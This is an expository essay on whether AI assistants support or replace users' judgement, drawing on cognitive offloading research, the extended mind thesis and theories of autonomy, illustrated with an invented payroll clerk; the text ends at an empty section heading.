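# When an AI assistant supports a person's judgement and when it replaces it

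## What people hand over to an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice, drafts text or carries out tasks when a user asks. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate more text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users in total, and announces agents that can take on continuing responsibilities as well as single requests.

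People sometimes ask AI assistants what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier marked roughly 6% of these as requests for advice on what the person should do, typically opening with "Should I…?". Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The 6% figure is a poor measure of how much judgement people give away. It leaves out requests for general opinions and decisions at work that have nothing to do with the user's personal life, such as which of two suppliers to choose. It also counts people who wanted a second view and then made up their own minds. Anthropic acknowledges that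 it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

Two people can type the same question, get the same reply and do the same thing next, but use the reply differently. One thinks the matter through with it, which is cognitive extension, the use of an outside resource as part of one's own thinking. The other lets the assistant settle the question and adopts the result without weighing the reasons, which is delegated judgement. To tell the two apart, we first need to name exactly what the person handed over.

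### Offloading, judgement and deference

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gave the standard account, with examples such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adds calculators for arithmetic and satellite navigation for finding the way. The term doesn't imply that offloading is harmful or that the user believes whatever the aid produces. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes offloading, which concerns how much of the work a person shifts onto an aid, from reliance, which concerns how far the person adopts the aid's output in their own judgement.

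Judgement here means settling what to believe, value or do by weighing reasons. Deciding whether a train leaves enough margin for a job interview takes some judgement, while looking up its departure time takes none. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly separates the merely informational things people store outside their heads, such as phone numbers, from beliefs, which carry a commitment that guides action, inference and further deliberation. A wrong number leads to a misdialled call, but someone who has come to believe that a neighbour is dishonest will interpret the neighbour's later actions in that light.

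Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without seeing the reasons for it. A patient who takes the tablets a doctor prescribes is usually right to defer. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias, by contrast, as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them, and traces the idea to research on aviation. A pilot with excellent reasons to trust an instrument in general still shows automation bias if they no longer look out of the window and so miss that the view contradicts the instrument.

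### A scale of tasks

The tasks that people give to an assistant differ in how much judgement they contain. Choosing a mortgage happens to involve the whole range.

| Task | In choosing a mortgage | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | Finding the interest rate in last week's letter | Everything the rate is needed for |
| Calculating | Working out the total cost over five years | Picking the sum to do and reading its result |
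| Summarising | Reducing two long offers to a page | Noticing what the page leaves out |
| Weighing evidence | Estimating how far to trust a forecast that rates will fall | Saying how much the outcome matters |
| Evaluating | Settling what the freedom to move house is worth | Acting on it or not |
| Deciding | Choosing which offer to sign | Carrying the choice out, or calling a halt |

Judgement properly begins with weighing evidence. Summarising is a borderline case, because whoever writes the summary has already chosen what matters. In a theoretical paper, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) points out that a summary or restatement can reveal relations a person had only partly seen, or can narrow the problem too early into a frame that is clear and fluent but too small. A reader who sees only the summary cannot easily tell which has happened.

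A notebook is at the bottom of this scale because it gives back what its owner put in. A calculator is one step higher because it performs an operation the user chose on numbers the user entered. An assistant, unlike either, can take a question such as "which of these should I sign?" and return an answer with reasons. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* that search engines take over memory and calculators take over computation, while generative AI (systems that produce new text or images) can also take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. Specialised systems have long recommended courses of action to pilots and doctors, but according to Ru, what is new is that one general-purpose system can take part in every stage of a task. It can restate the problem, propose answers, supply the standard for comparing them and help to check the result.

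People once worried about calculators too, but the comparison with AI assistants holds for only some kinds of work. Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, accept it for procedural work and retrieval, which are often sensible to hand over. They reject it for integrative reasoning, which draws many considerations together into an argument or an assessment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction. Students who used calculators, spreadsheets and search engines still did the reasoning themselves, whereas generative AI can be used to give up the reasoning itself. The paper calls this "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting the machine's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. Delegated judgement is broader, because it also includes people who first consider whether the source deserves trust but still do not weigh the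 reasons for the particular answer.

### Who does the work and who steers it

A task's place on the scale only partly describes what a person has handed over to the AI. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with one mathematics problem, who could have the AI submit the answer outright, have it solve the problem and then go over the AI's solution, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The student's share of the thinking differs in each case, even though the problem is the same.

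Ru distinguishes *execution locus*, which is who performs a given step, from *cognitive governance*, which is who sets the goal and the criteria, decides what comes next and when to stop, and makes the final judgement. Counting uses misses this difference, since two people may each call on an assistant ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. Execution and governance can also vary independently. One researcher may have an assistant do nearly all the searching and calculating but keep control of the question, the standard of evidence and the conclusion. Another may do most of the steps personally while following a framing and criteria that came from the assistant.

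To govern an AI assistant's work, a person needs the knowledge to judge it as well as the final say. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026), a conceptual paper about people who query AI systems for hours and produce little, compares such users to a manager with a junior colleague. The manager must know the field well enough to tell whether the junior's work is correct and complete, and without that knowledge is only approving it. An "accept" button, or a rule that a human must sign, ensures that someone approves the work but not that they can judge it.

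Users may not notice whether an AI assistant is supporting their judgement or replacing it. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 university students and early-career workers in three waves about *dependent* offloading (accepting answers with little evaluation and letting the AI structure the reasoning) and *autonomous* offloading (using its output to prompt or test one's own ideas). Both were associated with similar immediate benefits but different later outcomes. The correlation between them was only 0.08, so people who often did one were not much more likely to do the other often. The evidence is limited because all of it, including the later outcomes, is self-reported and shows only association. Still, the similar immediate benefits are a reason to distrust the feeling that a session went well, and the weak correlation is a reason to classify each use separately rather than sort people into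 good and bad users.

### Assistive, substitutive and disruptive offloading

*Outsourcing cognition* (Jose, Joseph and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article without new data, divides cognitive offloading into three levels. Assistive offloading supports a mental process that the person still carries out, as a reminder app does. Substitutive offloading replaces the process. The article's examples are auto-suggest and predictive search, which reduce the attention a person gives to the original material. In disruptive offloading, the person slips into passive acceptance and loses control over their own thinking and the ability to reflect on it.

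The top level is hard to use as Jose and colleagues describe it. Their description includes long-term damage, such as the erosion of recall through chronic reliance, which nobody can see in a single conversation. It also makes harm part of the definition, when whether this kind of use harms people should be investigated. Adhikari restates the levels by what the person hands over, which makes them easier to apply. Use is assistive when the AI finds a reference or converts a unit, substitutive when it summarises a body of literature so that the person doesn't have to read it, and disruptive when it determines what to think, which questions matter and what to conclude. Adhikari also predicts decline at the last level, but the label can be applied without that prediction.

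### One user and three requests

Teresa is an invented character who works in a hospital payroll office, is buying a flat, and uses one assistant for everything.

On Monday a woman asks her AI assistant for her solicitor's address, which she gave it last month. She copies the address from its reply onto an envelope.

On Wednesday she uploads two mortgage offers and asks for a comparison. The first has a lower rate but a penalty for leaving within five years, while the second costs more each month but lets her leave at any time. The assistant works out both totals and sets the terms side by side. She reads the comparison and chooses.

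On Friday she asks the assistant whether she should report a colleague whose overtime claims do not match the rota. It answers that she should, gives its reasons and drafts a message to the head of department. The answer seems sensible to her, and she sends the message unchanged.

Looking up the address is retrieval, which is assistive by any definition. The mortgage comparison involves retrieval, calculation and summary, and may stop there. Teresa does the evaluation herself if she weighs the penalty against the chance that she will have to move. If she takes whichever offer the layout seems to favour, she has let the summary replace her own decision. A log of the conversation would look the same in both cases. Friday's request is at the top of the scale. It includes weighing evidence (is the mismatch fraud or a clerical slip?), evaluating (what does she owe the hospital, and what does she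 owe him?) and deciding. Teresa carried out the decision herself by pressing send, but it is less clear whether she governed it. She raised the question, supplied the facts and could have stopped, but the answer, the reasons for it and the wording all came from the assistant.

### Three questions with separate answers

Asking whether Friday's exchange was a good or bad use of AI combines three separate questions.

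One question is whether the assistant is part of Teresa's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind, a claim known as the extended mind thesis. Their best-known example is Otto, who keeps in a notebook what others keep in memory. Monday's address closely resembles Otto's case, but Friday's advice doesn't, or at least not obviously.

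Another question is whether the judgement is hers. This is a question about autonomy, which means governing one's beliefs, values and actions by reasons and values that are one's own. People have prejudices that they absorbed in childhood and never examined, and these are not considered judgements just because they are in people's own heads. So even if the assistant were part of Teresa's mind, it would still be an open question whether she had made up her mind about her colleague.

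Whether she made a judgement herself is a separate question from whether it was accurate. If the assistant is right about the colleague, she did the correct thing, though perhaps on a judgement that was not her own. She may also weigh the mortgage offers entirely for herself and misjudge how likely she is to move. Her accuracy matters both with the assistant and without it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that a system may improve the joint result while weakening what the user can do unaided. Cash and colleagues expect the losses to fall more on the particular skills people offload than on basic capacities such as working memory.

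Even a plain drop in performance is ambiguous. If Teresa compares mortgages badly on a day when the assistant is down, she may have lost skill, or she may only be missing a useful resource. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) asks how anyone could tell which has happened. A short-sighted man reads badly without his glasses, but this doesn't show that the glasses damaged his eyes. To show that Teresa had lost skill, a tester would need to know how well she compared offers before she had the assistant, or how well similar people who never used one compare them.

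This determines the order of the checks. The first is to identify the task and who set its terms. The next three are whether the assistant counts as part of the user's mind, whether the resulting judgement is the user's own, and whether a person may hand over that judgement at all. Measurement comes after these, in experiments, tests of unaided skill and conversation records, because it is unclear what a score measures until the earlier questions are answered. Changes to the assistant's design come last.

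## Checking whether the assistant counts as part of the user's mind

If the extended mind thesis is right, Teresa may already know her solicitor's address even when she has to ask her AI assistant for it. Most people would say that she doesn't know it and has to look it up. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argue that an outside record is literally one of a person's beliefs if the person relies on it in the way most people rely on memory. A weaker view, embedded cognition, holds only that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of this view deny that anything in the environment is literally part of the mind.

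Whether the assistant counts as part of Teresa's mind matters because people aren't delegating when they use their own memory. If it were part of her mind, asking it would be more like remembering or thinking than taking advice, and it would seem odd to worry that she had let something else decide.

### The Tetris player

Clark and Chalmers discuss thinking before they turn to beliefs. In the computer game Tetris, the player has to fit falling shapes into gaps. One player imagines a shape turning to see whether it will fit. Another presses a button that turns it on the screen. A third, in a science-fiction future, has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. Turning the shape in imagination is plainly thinking, and it is hard to deny that turning it with the implant is thinking too. But the implant performs the same computation as the computer does when the player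 presses the button. The difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and appealing to the skull would be circular when the question is whether the mind stops there.

Real players often use the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers report calculations by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including about 200 to select the button, and about 1,000 in imagination. Kirsh and Maglio call turning a shape to test its fit an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world in order to help with thinking. Putting cement into a hole in a dam is different, because the person just wants the hole filled.

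Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from the game, called the parity principle. If a part of the world does a job that we would call thinking without hesitation if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. The rule compares what things do, regardless of what they are made of. It applies to a button on a screen because the player and the computer affect each other, and because the player would do worse without the button, just as a person does worse after losing part of the brain.

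An obvious objection to counting a game console as part of a player's mind is that the player can leave the console behind, but not their brain. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this, but they think it shows only that the connection has to be reliable. A calculator that its owner always carries would meet that requirement. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people lose some of their abilities when they are asleep or drunk.

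### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers use two invented characters to extend their argument from thinking to believing. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook, and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

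Clark says in *Memento's Revenge* that the most common response is still what he calls the "Otto 2-step", the claim that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook and formed a belief about the street when he read it. He answers that we could describe Inga in the same way, as someone who believed only that her memory held the address and then consulted it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing about why she walked to 53rd Street, and the same is true of Otto if he uses his notebook as smoothly and habitually as she uses her memory.

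Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto such a clear case. He uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it holds something relevant. He can access the information directly and without difficulty. He automatically endorses what he retrieves. He also consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers call the status of past endorsement as a criterion "arguable", since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark left it out of his later list. In a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa read the features as necessary and sufficient conditions. Chalmers replied in the comments that the features explain why the notion of belief applies so clearly to Otto. He wrote that together they may come close to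 being sufficient, but they are "certainly not necessary conditions". A resource that lacks one of them is therefore a less clear case, and for some resources there may be no definite answer about whether they count as part of the mind.

The meaning of "endorse" will matter a good deal for AI assistants. In the same comments, Chalmers explained endorsing something as, more or less, believing it at that moment. Clark says more specifically that endorsement is automatic when the person doesn't usually examine the information critically and trusts it about as much as a clear memory.

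### The Internet, the waiter and the accountant

Clark and Chalmers wrote long before AI assistants, but they considered some similar resources. They thought the Internet would probably fail on several counts to qualify as part of a user's mind, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Certain files on a person's own computer, they thought, might qualify. Clark later judged that looking things up on Google with a mobile device also fails, because users don't automatically endorse what they find.

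Other people can also hold one's beliefs. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might do something similar. Clark and Chalmers consider a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility central. They cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name. His wife Nell rarely forgot one, and she recognised people for him in crowded tournament lobbies. In a footnote, they ask whether the beliefs of a patient who always defers to a doctor about how to act on a disease might extend to the doctor, and answer "Perhaps so".

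Most of these people hold information that was already settled. The waiter knows what the customer likes because she has ordered it many times. If he recommends a new dish and she orders it, she has gained a new belief from him. An assistant can repeat what the user already believes and suggest something new, and it often does both in one reply.

### Four resources compared

| Resource | Constant use | Direct availability | Automatic endorsement | Past conscious endorsement |
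|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fact stored in an assistant's memory | If the user routinely asks for it | Usually | Often | Yes, if the user supplied it |
| A newly generated factual answer | Of the assistant, perhaps; of the answer, no | Once the user asks | Depends on the user | No |
| Advice on a personal decision | Rarely | Once the user asks | Depends on the user | No |

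Teresa supplied Monday's address herself and used it without checking, as Otto would. If she asked for it only once, her case lacks constant use. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less ready to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a book only once. But someone who keeps all their addresses, appointments and passwords in an assistant and asks for them every day would be very similar to Otto.

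Otto still gets his facts by reading his own handwriting, whereas an assistant may compose a reply from what it has stored. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a common way of giving a language model an outside memory, called retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a store of text for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model then writes a reply. The paper points out that telling the model to use the retrieved text does not by itself show that it has done so. An assistant built this way could have the right address stored and still give the wrong one. It could also store something the user never told it or endorsed, such as a guess that she is short of money, and she might not know the entry was there.

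An answer that the assistant composes for the first time differs from Otto's notebook in a more basic way. Otto's case depends on the claim that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. When an assistant answers a question nobody has asked it before, there is no earlier entry for the user to have believed. Dropping past endorsement from the list wouldn't change this, because the other features also describe how someone uses information that is already stored. Neither a new factual answer nor Friday's advice about the colleague can therefore be a belief that Teresa already held outside her head.

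The parity principle counts more things as part of the mind, because it covers processes as well as stored beliefs. If a process in Teresa's head had compared the overtime claims with the rota, considered what she owed to the hospital and to her colleague, and concluded that she should report him, we would call it thinking. Taken literally, the principle implies that the assistant's work on Friday could also be part of her thinking, at least if she were closely and reliably connected to the assistant. How close that connection is depends mostly on how much she trusts it.

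### Automatic endorsement and over-reliance

Otto's notebook is considered part of his memory largely because he relies on it without checking its accuracy. Clark accepts that it would stop being part of Otto's mind if he noticed someone tampering with it and became cautious. The same would happen if he became suspicious without good reason.

Suppose Teresa asks her assistant every day about the hospital's overtime rules and enters the figures it gives her without looking at the rulebook in her drawer. The less she checks, the more the assistant resembles Otto's notebook. But on a day when a figure is wrong, psychologists would call this over-reliance, which means following an assistant when it is wrong and the user could have known or found out. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* explains that people may accept what AI systems write without sufficiently checking its accuracy, because it is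 fluent and plausible. Teresa's habit of not checking is therefore a reason to count the assistant as part of her mind, and also a reason to criticise how she uses it.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that a language model used well "is consulted, not extended." In their view, it fails the classical conditions because nobody should endorse its output automatically. They cite research from 2024 in which language models, asked how sure they were, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% whether or not they were right. They also describe automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI systems go wrong.

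The argument is good against the claim that sensible users of AI are simply like Otto. It does not prove that a well-used assistant cannot be part of the mind, because it treats automatic endorsement as a necessary condition, which Chalmers denies. It shows only that someone who checks an assistant's answers is a less clear case than Otto.

Fallibility alone doesn't rule an assistant out either, because human memory is fallible too. Clark notes that people partly reconstruct what they remember, influenced by their mood, their goals and things they learned later, and that a clever experimenter can give them false memories. Nobody concludes from this that memory is outside the mind. But people act at once on a clear memory and hesitate over a hazy one, and Clark takes the clear memory as his standard of trust. An assistant's wrong answer can read as clearly as a right one, so the user may get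 no warning of when to hesitate.

Aizawa's post raises a problem for treating trust as a requirement. He imagines Dotto, who recalls names well but never trusts the names that come to mind. It would be strange to say that Dotto has no memory for names. Another philosopher, Daniel Weiskopf, suggested that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe what he remembers. If that is right, trust is needed for belief but may not be needed for a resource to be part of someone's mind. A user who always checked the assistant's answers could then still be thinking with it, although the answers would not count as her beliefs until she accepted them.

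### Learning what to trust

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that we should see both the threats and the promises of AI in that light. If so, the practical question is what to trust and when. Clark and Chalmers had already accepted that a relationship might meet their criteria in one domain but not in others. Someone can trust an accountant completely about last year's expenses but not at all about whom to marry. Similarly, Teresa could accept addresses and currency conversions from her assistant immediately, look up anything that affects a colleague's pay, and treat its opinion of the colleague as one among several. Her use of the assistant would then meet the criterion of automatic endorsement for some tasks but not others.

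This removes much of the conflict, if the user has good reasons for sorting the uses as she does. A danger remains because trust, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes it, is an unquestioning attitude. A person may question a resource carefully for months, find it sound and then stop questioning it. If the resource later changes, she is less likely to notice. The entries in Otto's notebook stay as he wrote them unless somebody interferes, but a company may replace the model behind an assistant without changing its name or interface.

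Another reply drops the requirement of automatic endorsement. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside a person that is coupled to them and helps them think. The definition also requires that removing the extender take away all of the benefit, or more than all if the person's abilities have atrophied and they end up worse than before they had it. An AI extender is one that carries out some kind of cognitive process itself, unlike a notebook. Margondai and colleagues prefer this idea to the classical conditions because an extender still counts as one when the person checks its output.

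Translation shows how extension differs from externalisation and internalisation. Someone may give a whole novel to a translation program and accept the result, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call externalisation or outsourcing. In internalisation, a reader studies the program's translation and learns elegant phrasing from it, until they can write that way without the program. In extension, a person who knows a little of both languages works through the text with the program, leaving it the easy sentences, translating herself the ones she expects it to get wrong, and correcting whatever makes no sense. The result can be much better than either could manage alone. She does well because she has learned where the program fails, so her scrutiny is part of how the two work together.

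Teresa's mortgage comparison could work the same way if she queried the totals, noticed a missing fee and asked for the sum again with a move in the third year. On Friday she asked a question and accepted the answer, much as the first translator did. The definition alone does not separate these cases, because someone who outsources a translation also loses the benefit when the program is gone. The difference depends on how closely person and tool are coupled, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the boundaries are sometimes blurry. They also think it crucial that an extender lacks autonomy. On their account, an agent that works on a task for days without its user would be a collaborator or a contractor, however much she trusted it.

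### Who starts the lookup

Margondai and colleagues mention that Clark, writing with Smart and Clowes, has found a convergence between the extended mind thesis and the way engineers build language models. Smart and colleagues asked whether the model, rather than its user, has an extended mind. They connected one of OpenAI's models to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, called the result Digital Andy, and compared the model with Otto and the database with his notebook.

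One possible objection was that the database was partly redundant because the model had already learned something about Clark's philosophy in training. Smart and colleagues answered by imagining that Inga also has a notebook. If she uses it exactly as Otto uses his, it makes no difference that she could have remembered the address instead. In the end, the case against Digital Andy was that a separate program searched the database and passed the results to the model, whereas Otto decides to open his notebook. A footnote adds that this conclusion is the lead author's and that the others do not all agree on its importance.

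Both points are relevant to users, although the paper does not apply them this way. Even if Teresa can compare mortgages herself, the assistant could still be part of her thinking when she uses it. But it may matter whether she asks the assistant a question or it brings something up unasked. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, consider homes and classrooms full of devices that learn about people and act in the background without being asked. They find that the classical conditions of trust and reliable access do not describe such settings well.

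### Midtended cognition

The classical criteria also assume that the resource contributes nothing of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, compare older tools to a potter's clay. The potter's ideas change as the clay resists and yields, but only the potter is trying to make a pot. Generative AI, in their comparison, is like clay that has begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

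They call the result *midtended cognition*, a blend of "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a generative system's output becomes part of a person's own intentional process of making something, and the person keeps some sense of being the author of what is made. Their opening example involves no computer. You are telling colleagues that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too difficult in some way, and you can't think of the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse". You accept the word as your own and use it to finish expressing an opinion you already held.

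Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class most exchanges with a chatbot as conversation: the user sends a request, waits and receives a whole paragraph or picture. Midtended cognition happens in smaller steps, as when a system suggests the next few words while someone is still writing, or completes a line of code. On Friday the assistant gave Teresa a finished message, so on this account she was in a conversation, much as if she had asked a colleague to write it. If she had typed the message herself and accepted suggestions phrase by phrase, the assistant would have been more closely involved in her thinking, and she might have found it harder to say afterwards which parts had come from it.

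Close integration therefore does not guarantee that the result is the person's own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner wearing AI glasses with a small speaker. As she hesitates over the wine, the speaker names one that suits the meal and her tastes. She orders it and feels that she chose it, but the wine's producer has paid for the suggestion, and two other wines on the list would have suited her equally well. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's definition requires only this sense of authorship, which they say does not guarantee that the result is authentically the person's.

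### Objections to the thesis itself

All of this assumes that a mind can extend beyond the body, which many philosophers deny. A common objection is that the thesis confuses what causes a thought with what is part of one. Gertler points out in *The Narrow Mind* that Otto's notebook affects where he walks only by giving him a conscious belief about the street. Taking the notebook away would change what he does, but so would taking away the sidewalk, and nobody thinks the sidewalk is part of his mind. Frederick Adams and Aizawa are the best-known critics of this step from coupling (being causally connected to a mind) to constitution (being part of one).

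Clark also answers Adams and Aizawa's argument that marks on paper mean something only by convention, while brain states have meaning in their own right. He replies that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning is just as conventional, and that this is certainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa also doubt that there could be a science of extended minds, because biological memory follows regular patterns that notebooks, photograph albums and tattoos don't share. Clark answers that the mechanisms inside the head may turn out to be just as mixed. The important point for him is that a notebook entry, unlike a sidewalk, guides Otto's reasoning and action as a stored belief would.

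Gertler accepts that Otto's entries and Inga's stored memories have the same status, and concludes that neither is strictly part of the mind. Only what a person is consciously thinking, feeling or wanting at the time would qualify. This view is consistent but hard to accept. While Inga is thinking about lunch, her knowledge of the museum's location, her own address and her friends' names would all lie outside her mind in the strict sense. Clark and Chalmers call such a view extreme, though they grant that it may be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief.

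Kim Sterelny's objection is the most relevant to AI assistants. He agrees that tools greatly increase what people can think, but he regards them as scaffolding outside the mind. As Clark reports the argument, signals within the body pass between parts that evolved to cooperate, whereas notebooks and other tools are in a shared space where other people may deceive or sabotage. People are therefore wary of information from outside in a way they aren't of their own memories. Clark replies that people are often not wary of it at all, which stage magicians exploit. When someone's guard is down, he argues, information from outside works much like information from within. If Otto never worries that tricksters are forging his handwriting, that may be because his notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

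Clark's reply to Sterelny is reasonable for a notebook in someone's pocket. But an assistant belongs to a company with its own interests in what users believe and buy, and users have had only a few years to learn what to guard against. Their defences may be low only because they haven't yet found out how secure the assistant is. Clark still counts low defences towards the assistant's being part of the user's mind, so his reply doesn't answer Sterelny's worry about manipulation, even if it refutes Sterelny's view of where the mind ends.

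### Being part of a mind and making up one's mind

The philosopher Keith Butler objected that the brain always makes the final decision, so nothing outside it can belong to the real cognitive system. Clark answers that most of what is inside the head doesn't make the final decision either. A person's stored knowledge decides nothing, but it would be absurd to leave it out of the mind. This answer works, but it also means that something can belong to a person's mind without helping to govern it. Clark says elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, that in extended thinking the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". This is obviously true of Otto and his notebook, but it may not be true of a person whose assistant supplies the options, the reasons and the conclusion.

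Gertler describes a demon who controls what Elsa believes and has all four features of Otto's notebook. He never sleeps, so he is always available. Elsa needs no effort to receive the beliefs he gives her, and she endorses them automatically because she cannot resist them. In a sense she also endorsed them in the past, since she once took the demon for a virtuous creature and gave him permission to decide what she should believe. Gertler takes this as a reason to reject the extended mind thesis, and expects Clark and Chalmers to reply that the demon is part of Elsa's mind. Their disagreement hardly matters to the question of whose judgement results, because Elsa isn't governing what she believes even if the demon is part of her mind.

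An ordinary user could come close to this. Suppose that Teresa decided a year ago that the assistant was wiser than she was, and now asks it about every difficulty at work and does what it tells her. She uses it constantly, it is always available, she endorses its answers automatically, and she endorsed it in general beforehand. Few assistants could be more closely integrated into someone's life, yet her decision to report the colleague would still have come from the assistant. Suppose instead that she has never asked an assistant for advice before. She reads its answer suspiciously, checks the rota herself, thinks of an innocent explanation that it missed, and decides to speak to the colleague first. The judgement is hers, even though the assistant is not part of her mind.

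The four features are good evidence of how closely a resource is integrated into a person's thinking. They suggest how much she would lose if the assistant were down for a day. They also suggest how serious it would be if someone altered what it had stored, since Clark and Chalmers think that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Whether a judgement is her own depends on other things, such as how she reached it and whether, on reflection, she would approve of both the judgement and how she reached it.

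## Checking whether the resulting judgement is the user's own

Teresa reported her colleague after asking an AI assistant a question and reading its answer. Nobody forced her to, but the judgement may still not have been her own. Philosophers who write about autonomy have tried for more than fifty years to say when a person's judgement is not their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides autonomy into competence, which includes the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, which means acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. The entry also distinguishes being an autonomous person from being autonomous about one thing. For example, a smoker who can't stop may still govern the rest of her life well. Teresa is a competent adult, so the only question is whether Friday's judgement was her own.

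A judgement can be a person's own even if it didn't start with them. As John Christman wrote in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), "no person is self-made", and everyone's values have a history that includes other people. A useful test has to separate influences that leave a judgement the person's own from those that don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why.

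### Approving of one's own motives

In his 1971 account of free will, Harry Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their desires, which he calls second-order desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt, quoted on a Pomona College course page). Others have applied this idea to autonomy, holding that an action is a person's own when the person wants to be moved by the desire behind it.

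Suppose Teresa sent the message partly because she wanted to be rid of an awkward problem before the weekend. Her decision fails Frankfurt's test if she would hate to think that this had moved her, and passes if she wouldn't mind.

Gerald Dworkin's version is similar but has an extra requirement. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he argues that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and the way she comes to identify with them meets certain procedural conditions.

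The extra requirement matters because approval may be no more a person's own than the desire she approves of. One difficulty is a regress, because if a desire needs a second-order desire to make it hers, the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Gary Watson's 1975 reply that this is just an "arbitrary" refusal to go further. Frankfurt later admitted that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure" and came to rely on an attitude he called satisfaction.

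The other difficulty is that someone may have manipulated the approval as well. Suppose Teresa feels uneasy on Saturday and asks the assistant whether she did the right thing. It tells her she did, and she feels better. She now approves of her decision, but her approval came from the assistant, as the decision did. Dworkin's procedural conditions are supposed to exclude cases like this, but it is hard to state them without in effect requiring the approval to be autonomous, and autonomy is what the test was meant to explain.

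Requiring approval can also be too strict a test. People have traits they don't approve of but that are obviously theirs. If Teresa thinks she is too soft on her colleagues, and so wishes she weren't about to let the matter drop, letting it drop is still her decision.

### Two meanings of "endorse"

Philosophers often call this kind of approval "endorsement". In the literature on autonomy, a person reflectively endorses a judgement when she examines it, or the way she came to it, and approves. Clark and Chalmers used the word in nearly the opposite sense about Otto, who automatically endorses an entry in his notebook when he accepts it without examining it.

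Friday's judgement can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Teresa read the assistant's answer, found it sensible and acted on it, much as Otto acts on his notebook. If on Sunday she remembers that she has worked with this man for six years and never thought of asking him about the claims, and she wishes she hadn't decided that way, then she endorsed the judgement automatically but not reflectively. If she had instead distrusted the answer, checked the rota, rung the ward to ask whether anyone had swapped shifts, and ended up agreeing with the assistant, she would have endorsed the judgement reflectively but not automatically.

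A person can also endorse an answer automatically and later, on reflection, endorse the habit of doing so. Teresa copies her solicitor's address without thinking, and if asked, she would say that checking it would be a waste of time. A questionnaire that asked users whether they "endorse" an assistant's answers would therefore be hard to interpret, because people who check everything and people who check nothing could both say yes.

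### How the judgement came about

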